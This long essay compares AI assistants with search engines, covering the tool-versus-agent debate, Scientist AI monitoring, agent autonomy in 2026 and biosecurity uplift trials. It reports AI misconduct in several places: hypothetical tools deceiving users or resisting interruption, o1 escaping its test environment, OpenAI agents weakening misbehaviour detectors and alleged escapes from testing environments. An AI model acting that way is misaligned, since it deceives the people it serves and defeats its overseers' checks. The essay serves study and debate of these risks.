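Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* apply to the tool itself, even before anyone connects it to anything. One is that no program can consider every possible action. Google Maps, for example, does not check every route. It uses shortcuts to find a good one, and the route it finds depends on those shortcuts. On harder problems, the search method affects the result even more.

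Karnofsky had imagined "predict" as the human method of prediction running on better hardware. Yudkowsky replies that people learned to solve every position of a Rubik's cube within 20 moves only by studying the puzzle's structure and then writing a program that works differently from a brain. A planner that did better than humanity on such problems would therefore have to do original research and write new programs. The simple function called "predict" would then contain most of what makes an advanced AI hard to understand, though this does not prove that the planner must act in the world.

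Yudkowsky's other objection is to "report". He points out that the full reasons for a chess move or a protein design may be too long for anyone to follow, so the program needs a rule for selecting what to tell the user. If the rule is to make the user's beliefs as accurate as possible, the program must model the user's mind and choose words for their effect on it. If the rule is to bring about the result the user asked for, a false statement may work better than a true one. In an example Yudkowsky takes from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports a hopeless prognosis because it predicts that this would drive the patient to suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

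A defender of tools can reply that this program is badly designed. A commenter quoted in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that a proper tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, never picking a presentation for its effects. Whether that works depends on what the program scores. Suppose plan A is worth 100 points if people carry it out, but they would accept it only 20 percent of the time, while plan B is worth 60 and they would accept it 90 percent of the time. A rejected plan is worth nothing.

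| What the program displays | Score if people carry it out | Chance that they accept it | Expected score of displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described fully | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Plan B, described fully | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Plan A, without its main drawback | 100 | 95% | 95 |

A program that scores plans on the assumption that people carry them out will choose plan A and gain nothing by hiding the drawback, whereas one that scores the effect of displaying plans will choose the misleading description. Karnofsky clearly meant his program to be the first kind, and nothing in his sketch rewards persuasion. But developers train today's assistants partly on ratings from people who read the answers, which is closer to scoring the effect of displaying them. Raters often approve of text that is fluent but wrong, so even an assistant that never acts may learn to give answers that please people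 more than they inform them.

In *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012), the researcher Stuart Armstrong supposes that someone asks a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. He expects it to return a list that begins with thousands of ways of killing or lobotomising everyone and may contain no good option. An optimist might expect a short list with "kill everyone" above "cure all diseases", from which people can simply choose the second. Even the list Armstrong expects would be useful, since the developers could correct the program's understanding of the goal and try again.

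But real plans would not have such clear labels. They would have steps like funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and people would depend on the program's summary to learn where those steps led. Armstrong concludes that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. People can't teach the program to summarize well just by comparing summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. They could train it on small problems whose answers they know and spot-check the rest, which he considers weak protection, though better than nothing.

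Armstrong does find one advantage in a tool. If a plan began with a series of murders, people would stop following it after the first few, so a tool that took this into account would not propose it. But the same reasoning favours plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. In *Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014), he adds that the user's most powerful resource is often the AI itself, so the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. People could refuse if the tool reported this openly. Armstrong's point is therefore strongest if the plan achieves the same thing indirectly, for instance by having people consult the tool at every step and always do as it recommends.

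In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that part of the danger arises while a program is searching for a plan, before it reports anything. A powerful search may find something that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. In one of his examples, researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers, which met the test but would have been useless anywhere else. Bostrom also suggests that a sufficiently sophisticated program would plan its own search, including what data and computing power to use. It might then find that the search would go better if it acquired more computers and prevented people from interrupting it. The danger then depends on whether the program can do anything besides calculate while it searches. An assistant that runs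 programs and browses the web before it answers can already affect the world in small ways.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a safe tool is possible, people may not keep it as a tool. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic and a technical reason to expect agents to replace tools. The economic reason is that customers want results more than advice. Drivers use Google Maps to get somewhere, and most would be happy to get there without driving. Having a person approve every action also slows the result down. By Amdahl's law, a trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human supervisor can never become more than twice as fast unless the wait gets shorter.

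How much human approval slows a system down depends on how fast the rest of the system is. In the table, a person always takes five minutes to approve an action, while the system takes less and less time to prepare it.

| System's time per action | Share of total time spent on approval | Speed gained by removing approval |
|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | 8% | 1.09 times |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 2 times |
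| 30 seconds | 91% | 11 times |

A company using the slowest system would give up little by keeping the supervisor, but one using the fastest would have competitors who could do eleven times as much work by removing theirs. The supervisor is just as quick and careful in every row, so the pressure to stop asking for approval comes from improvements in the machine. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change. A company may also have good reasons of its own to keep the supervisor where a mistake would do far more harm than a delay.

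The technical reason is that a system that can act also learns better. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. To find it to within a degree, she needs about a thousand tests if she sets evenly spaced temperatures in advance, but only ten if she uses each result to choose the next temperature, always testing the middle of the remaining range. An AI that chooses its own data has the same advantage over one that receives a fixed set. Gwern also imagines a robot arm that learns from recordings of random movements. Hardly any of the recordings would show the arm picking something up, so it would have very few successes to learn from, whereas an arm that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve with each attempt.

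Gwern also argues that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool, because an agent that only answers questions is a tool. This holds as long as the agent has had enough experience to learn when not to act. The argument is correct, but many of the actions Gwern lists take place inside the computer. A program can choose which part of a picture to examine, how long to calculate or which examples to train on without sending an email or a prescription. Karnofsky's tool could also recommend an experiment and leave people to carry it out. This would be practical for the engineer's ten tests, but not for the enormous number of practice games behind a superhuman Go program. The technical argument therefore gives developers a strong reason to let systems act in simulations and other closed settings. Outside them, it mostly reduces to the economic argument, since people could take the actions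 themselves if they were faster.

Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a pure tool. So many drivers follow its routes that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, and Google presumably tests versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. Together, the program, its owner and its users affect the world and adjust to the results, much as an agent does. The same could be true of a search engine whose owner changes the ranking in response to clicks. In both cases, though, users can still choose a different road or link.

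### Proposals to keep AI within bounds

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a future economy of AI services, each of which delivers a particular result within a limited time and budget. One service might translate documents and another design an engine. A client who wanted a plan could have several systems propose options and others criticise them, then choose one personally. Creating new services would itself be a service, so the whole collection could become superhuman at every task without any one system pursuing a lasting goal of its own. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which Drexler says he assumes that concerns about agents are important.

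Bostrom had argued in 2014 that the economy contains far too many tasks for anyone to write special software for each, so software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Later developments partly support both views. One general language model now does what would once have taken thousands of separate programs, as Bostrom expected, but companies mostly use it for bounded jobs, as Drexler expected. The Claude agents that searched DNA databases ran for 21 hours, and OpenAI's agents worked on the equations of fluid flow for 88 hours. However, a time limit does not restrict what an agent does while it runs, and someone can always start another job where the last one ended.

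The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One of its two parts would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would weigh many theories rather than commit to a single one, and would express its uncertainty as probabilities. It would treat a sentence in its data as evidence of what somebody wrote, which may or may not be true. The design is meant to avoid the goals that a model might acquire when developers train it to imitate or please people.

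Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. This partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because a machine can check actions much faster than a person. But the threshold would have to be very low. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, it will cause one about every hundred days on average. Such a system would also no longer be a pure tool, since its answers would take effect without anyone reading them.

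The 2025 paper was a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June of that year to carry it out. The plan's success depends on whether a system that only predicts can become good enough to supervise the best agents, even though agents can learn from what they do. Supervision might be easier than acting well, just as checking a crossword answer is easier than finding it. But predicting the harm from an unfamiliar action may require much the same knowledge as planning that action.

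### What agents were doing in late 2026

AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it take more initiative. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

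The companies' own research departments are among the heaviest users of agents. *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much OpenAI's coding agents were speeding up the company's work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that the agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
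|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded unaided in 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs OpenAI's models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise in their success rate since March does not measure ability alone. Even with the same agents, the rate would rise if researchers learned to avoid hopeless tasks and fall if they tried harder ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

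An agent can be worth using even if it often fails. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the whole task herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time, she spends an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, instead of 180. Using the agent saves her time on average if it succeeds more than about 11 percent of the time. This assumes she notices every failure and that failed attempts do no damage. Those assumptions are reasonable when the agent produces a draft she reads before using, but less so when it has already changed something.

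Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention. OpenAI stressed that people still chose its research priorities, judged the results and decided whether to deploy systems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company again described people as "still central to AI development" when it published the later figures. But the share of tasks in which nobody intervened between the request and the result had doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and almost tripled for the longer ones.

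Some agents have also done things their developers did not want. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour by AI. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing environments. No court has ruled on those claims yet, but OpenAI's own report is evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that people would connect AI to the world only when they were very confident it was safe.

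### A slow step or a difference in kind

There are several stages between advice and unsupervised action, and a hospital could move through them one at a time.

| Arrangement | What the doctor does | When a wrong prescription takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Writes the prescription herself | After she has written it |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each prescription | After she has accepted it |
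| Veto | Has an hour to stop each prescription | After an hour, unless she stops it |
| Later review | Reads a record at the end of the week | Before she has seen it |

Karnofsky suggested that people might let a tool collect data with less and less review as each step proved to work. If a doctor has accepted a tool's last thousand prescriptions without a change, dropping her approval of the next one seems only to remove a delay, since she would almost certainly have given it.

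This reasoning works best for single actions that people understand in advance, and is much less convincing for a long series in which each action depends on the result of the one before. Approving 10,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take a person more than 83 hours. Approving the whole plan at the start would be quicker, but the agent decides most of its actions as it goes along, so the person can approve only a goal and some limits. Letting the agent act without approval for each action saves time, but it also leads to actions that nobody has considered.

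An agent meets the definition of a qualitative shift because even a perfect search engine would need someone to use its results. This is true even though a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by changing a few lines of code. Machines that act automatically are not new. A thermostat turns on the heating by itself, and Yudkowsky points out that a car adjusts its fuel mixture and a computer reallocates its memory in the same way. An agent that writes its own programs and plans differs from these machines because nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

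How much this matters depends on whether people can undo what the agent does. Software developers can restore yesterday's version of a program, so they can let an agent make hundreds of changes and examine the result afterwards. A hospital could let an agent book blood tests by itself but require a doctor to sign every prescription, because staff can cancel a needless appointment but can't take back a dose a patient has swallowed.

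## Dangerous knowledge and the comparison with the internet

Requiring a doctor to sign every prescription protects patients from a machine's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a person from using the machine to do harm. In 2023, Nielsen argued that superhuman AI would be dangerous even "purely as a tool", because it would greatly increase the power of whoever used it. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) adds that the debate has focused too much on machines that escape human control. People who find this implausible then dismiss the whole danger, although an obedient machine could also pose it.

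His argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Recipes for ruin exist. This is Nielsen's term for cheap, easily followed ways to cause a civilisation-ending catastrophe.
2. A superhuman AI could find one.
3. The safeguards on at least one such AI will fail.
4. Somebody will then use the recipe.

None of these claims requires the AI to differ in kind from a search engine. Nielsen accepts the objection that his real worry is scientific ingenuity put to destructive use, whatever its source. AI matters because it could supply much more of that ingenuity.

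### Whether there is anything to find

The claim that recipes for ruin exist is Nielsen's version of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets far better at policing individuals and governing itself as a whole. Nielsen makes the simpler claim that the urn contains a black ball.

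Nuclear weapons show how this might have happened already. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was so simple that he was unwilling to explain it. According to Nielsen, at least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Physicists did not make the material scarce, and if a common metal had worked as well, the same knowledge would have been far more dangerous.

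Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin today, but this is weaker evidence that none exists than it may seem, partly because nobody would be left to report it if one had been used, and partly because people have made discoveries slowly. Suppose one in 1,000 major discoveries is a recipe for ruin. A civilisation that makes five major discoveries a year would find one after 200 years on average, and one that makes 100 a year would find one after ten. AI could therefore increase the danger just by speeding up discoveries that people could have made without it, because they would have less time to prepare.

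A common reply is that weapons need materials, equipment and experiments as well as knowledge. This has been true of every weapon so far, but a plan that needs rare materials or years of laboratory work is not cheap and easy, so it is not a recipe for ruin. The sceptic is therefore arguing that such obstacles always exist and that the urn has no black balls. That may be right, and nobody has shown otherwise. However, the obstacles can shrink. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then carried out a standard piece of DNA work correctly.

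### Whether AI could find it

Nielsen expects dangerous discoveries to come with useful ones, because a deep understanding of nature makes both possible. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials, electronics and much of molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have learned only the harmless parts. On this view, a machine that understood disease well enough to cure it would also understand a good deal about how to cause it.

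There is little evidence so far that AI can find dangers nobody has thought of. The best-known candidate is a project, published in *Science* in 2026, in which Samuel King and colleagues used a model trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect only bacteria. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, who still wants such work to stop, doubts that the results were truly new. The essay compares the model to one that has studied 134 copies of a famous poem, receives the first line and produces a slightly altered version of the rest. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models getting better at answering questions about biology but still struggling with one design task from beginning to end.

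These findings are about current models, whereas Nielsen's argument is about machines that outdo people at nearly everything. They show that the danger he describes has not arrived, but they are little help in predicting how long that will remain true.

### Whether safeguards would hold everywhere

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block them, and these measures often work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for RAND, an American research organisation, on their use of specialist biology software. Many of the models could name a suitable program for a task about 80 percent of the time, but they did worse on realistic scenarios and operated the software unreliably. The proprietary models also frequently refused to help when a question carried some risk.

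Safeguards are difficult to maintain because they have to work on every sufficiently capable system. If each of 100 developers has a 99 percent chance of keeping its safeguards intact for a year, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37 percent. Real failures are not independent, but Nielsen gives reasons to expect many of them. Good ideas spread and computing gets cheaper, so less careful groups can later build what one careful company can build today. Governments also disagree about what "safe" means, and armed forces are unlikely to accept a model that withholds information from them. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly released model much more helpful with dangerous biology. Making every system safe forever would seem to require watching everybody, which Nielsen considers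 dangerous in itself.

The safeguards may be enough even if they hold only for a while. If careless developers trail careful ones by a year, defenders have that year to use the best models first. How much this helps depends on whether defence is as easy as attack.

### Who would use it, and who would stop them

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, but some have tried. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Police later found enough nerve gas to kill over four million people, according to a historian whom Nielsen quotes.

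Aum is evidence for both sides. It had the intent, money and staff but still fell far short of its aims, so turning knowledge into mass death must be difficult. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked. A rough calculation shows why the number of capable people matters. Suppose one person in ten million would use a recipe for ruin. If 20,000 specialists could carry it out, the expected number of users is 0.002, but if two billion people with an assistant could, it is 200.

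Experts may also be the users to monitor. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic published in September, in which scientists had used Claude for biology research that worried the company. Anthropic blocked them, though Gounder points out that no law required it to.

Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that institutions would prevent the catastrophe even if AI companies didn't. Governments can control equipment, police can investigate, and both can use AI. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* lists several places to intervene, including the AI models, the companies that make DNA, and the agencies that watch for outbreaks. Scientists sometimes act first, as did a group of biologists Nielsen mentions, who publicly abandoned a line of research once they saw where it might lead. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*,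 a Japanese article from September 2026, reports that quite a few scientists consider the present safeguards sufficient.

History offers some encouragement. An international treaty largely dealt with the hole in the ozone layer. Nielsen grew up with dire forecasts of overpopulation and came to believe that people often solve such problems in ways few had foreseen. But institutions usually learn from small failures before a large one, and this takes time. Pappas found that research was already outpacing regulation in August 2026, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* Experts can also misjudge what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

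This reply again depends on the pace of change. A vaccine programme that takes two years is a good defence against a danger that takes ten years to spread from specialists to the public, but a poor one if the danger spreads in six months.

### "Can't you just Google this?"

Nielsen argues that an assistant can add to the danger even when the facts it uses are already on the web, because combining scattered results from the literature is much of what an outstanding scientist does. For example, the papers on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome were available to anyone, but nobody connected them until someone read both. Nielsen thinks it was reasonable to object that early language models added nothing by repeating public facts. As assistants get better at combining results, he argues, society must rely on safeguards rather than on the assistants' incompetence.

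Researchers can test the objection by giving one group access to the internet and another group access to both the internet and an assistant, then setting both groups the same tasks. The difference in their results is the assistant's uplift, which should be close to zero if the objection is right.

Early trials found no statistically significant advantage in giving people an AI assistant as well as the internet. In a 2024 study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams plan imaginary biological attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 15 teams and a *p*-value of 0.64 for that study, which means that a gap at least as large as the one found would appear 64 percent of the time if the assistant made no difference. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88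 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither increase was statistically significant. Trials of this size can miss a moderate effect, so the results are stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against any effect at all.

By 2025, opinion had begun to shift. Anthropic reported that, in a small trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as an internet-only group. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that existing models could already guide a motivated user. Two much more thorough trials then produced results that seem to contradict each other.

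### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one long task, either with the models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

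Across eight sets of tasks, the novices' odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 4.16 times as high with the models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, making it roughly three and a half times as high. Novices with the models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

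| Test | Novices, internet alone | Novices with models | Experts, internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so specialists with more time might do better. On a third test, in molecular biology, the experts still led, 32.5 percent to 25.3 percent.

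The best model alone scored 49.2 percent on that third test, nearly twice the score of novices using the models. The same pattern appeared on most tests, as one would expect when reviewers spoil more right answers than they fix. Most of the novices did try to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard short-answer questions, was an exception, with novices using models scoring 27.8 percent and the best model alone scoring 21.1 percent.

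The models did not help on one long task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper. Participants with only the internet scored 58 percent, and those with models scored 53 percent. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result harder to interpret, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models would have been most useful for finding the relevant literature, which participants already had. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks came from the models acting as better search engines.

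The trial's result on safeguards is also discouraging. Of the participants with models, 89.6 percent gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. Some of these participants may simply never have triggered a refusal, but the researchers had chosen the questions for their relevance to biological risk.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a properly equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks were ordinary molecular biology steps that together model the reconstruction of a virus. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and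 the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, is four people against five. The models did not help novices complete the whole sequence, but they did seem to help with parts of it. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect.

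The trial had less power to detect an effect than planned because fewer people finished than its designers expected. They had predicted that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the other group would finish. With so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Others also overestimated how many would finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and experienced forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the other group. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent.

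### Why the two results differ

Chance alone does not explain the gap. If the models had also multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 in the laboratory, about 17 of the 77 people would have finished, but only four did.

The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it. A wrong decision early in an experiment can also waste a fortnight and all the work that depends on it, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses one mark.

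Bad advice explains some of the rest. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, to review the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on a decision that participants made at the computer before any practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people with access to models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 had combined materials and a method that could have worked, and 41 percent of that group succeeded.

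The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, so better advice might not have raised everyone else to 41 percent. Even so, the models' mistakes had caused some of the failures that people had blamed on clumsy hands. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. They separate routine techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They hold that basic skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. The laboratory trial supports the distinction better than it supports the claim about misuse. More than half of the internet-only group learned to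 grow cells, which many had thought especially dependent on experience. But hardly anyone in either group finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even though the trial made them easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and testing each task separately.

### Trials since then, and the thresholds companies use

Both trials tested models from 2025. Luca Righetti, one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, explains in a post for METR (2026) why such evidence arrives late. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes a large trial every six months, alongside quicker tests of each model. No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. After learning the first result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7 percent of novices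 with models to finish in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

Later computer-based trials point to larger effects, especially for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such people may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model in 2026, describes trials in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 for written plans when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

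The comparison has begun to shift from the internet to other AI models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the company Reflection compared its model Beam with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for statistical significance. Its design makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, because a malicious user who can't use Beam would probably turn to another assistant instead of Google. But if every developer compares its model with the last one, each may truthfully report that its model adds very little, even as the total advantage over the internet keeps growing. Ten successive models that each raise a malicious user's odds of success by 15 percent would together multiply those odds by about four.

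Companies also set thresholds in advance for when they must add protections. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. As MCNAIR explains in an outside review of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need, or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic (2026) revised the wording of the higher threshold in May.

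Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold, and it treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower but not the higher one. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company concluded in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the company's tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the protections that Anthropic promises for such models, whatever its competitors do: filters for dangerous requests, limits on access, and security against theft. Anthropic therefore releases the same model in two forms, one for the public with strict biology safeguards and one for vetted organisations.

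These decisions can be reasonable even though assistants made no clear difference in the trial, which tested older models and complete novices. A company that waited for laboratory proof would have to release its model before protecting it. Righetti likewise recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. When the forecasters were asked to suppose that a future trial found 25 percent of novices succeeding with models and 5 percent without, their median estimate for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

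### Uplift and differences in kind

Although uplift is a good measure of whether an assistant gives people more than the internet does, it doesn't reliably show whether the assistant does something different in kind. Pocket calculators would give enormous uplift to people doing long division, but nobody thinks this makes a calculator a new sort of mind. An assistant might also combine evidence and make plans, which no search engine does, and still produce no uplift because its plans were bad.

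The size of the uplift also depends heavily on the length of the task. Suppose an assistant raises a novice's chance of getting each step right from 50 to 70 percent. The novice is then 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a single step. The chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from about 0.1 to 2.8 percent, a 29-fold increase, though nearly everyone still fails. The assistant is the same in both cases, so a large ratio doesn't prove a qualitative shift. A small ratio on a single task could still mean a large effect on a whole project. The average novice's failure also wouldn't be very reassuring if a few unusually able or persistent people succeeded.

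Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the models alone is more informative. An uplift trial measures how much an assistant improves a person's performance on a task. When the model scores higher without the novice, it is more revealing to ask what the person contributes. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents without people, and all of the agents beat the median expert on three computer-based biology tasks. If that became true of laboratory work as well, the person might contribute only the wish for a result, which would never have happened with a better search engine.

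Neither kind of trial can test for a recipe for ruin. The researchers chose tasks whose answers they knew so that they could mark them, but a recipe for ruin would be something nobody had thought of. Anthropic's higher threshold comes closest because it concerns novel weapons, but a company can only look for abilities that might lead to one. An assistant could also be dangerous without differing in kind from a search engine. Historians of technology could still classify it as a form of search if it only found, explained and connected published results, even if it did so well enough to give a small group the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

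## Dependence on assistants, for individuals and societies

One last proposed test of whether assistants differ in kind from search engines is whether people who rely on them could go back to doing without. Dependence alone would not set assistants apart, since few people could now manage without writing or electricity. The more specific worry is that assistants weaken the abilities people would need to replace them, or to notice when an assistant is failing. A search engine keeps its users in practice because it leaves the reading and combining to them, whereas an assistant does that work itself. If her assistant stopped working tomorrow, the doctor choosing between two blood thinners could go back to a search engine only if she still knew how to compare the drug labels and judge the trials.

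### Learning from summaries and from links

Marketing researchers Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared language models with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, published in 2025. In the basic design, which Melumad describes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, the researchers randomly assigned people to learn about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, using either a language model or an ordinary Google search for as long as they liked. Participants then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used the language model felt they had learned less, and their advice contained less. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had researched it. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these raters found the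 advice based on a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

The abstract quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports that language model users gained shallower knowledge even when both groups received the same core facts, which suggests that worse information isn't the only cause. Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to how people learn, which is by choosing, comparing and combining sources. A finished summary removes the need to do this. If they are right, better summaries won't prevent the shallower knowledge.

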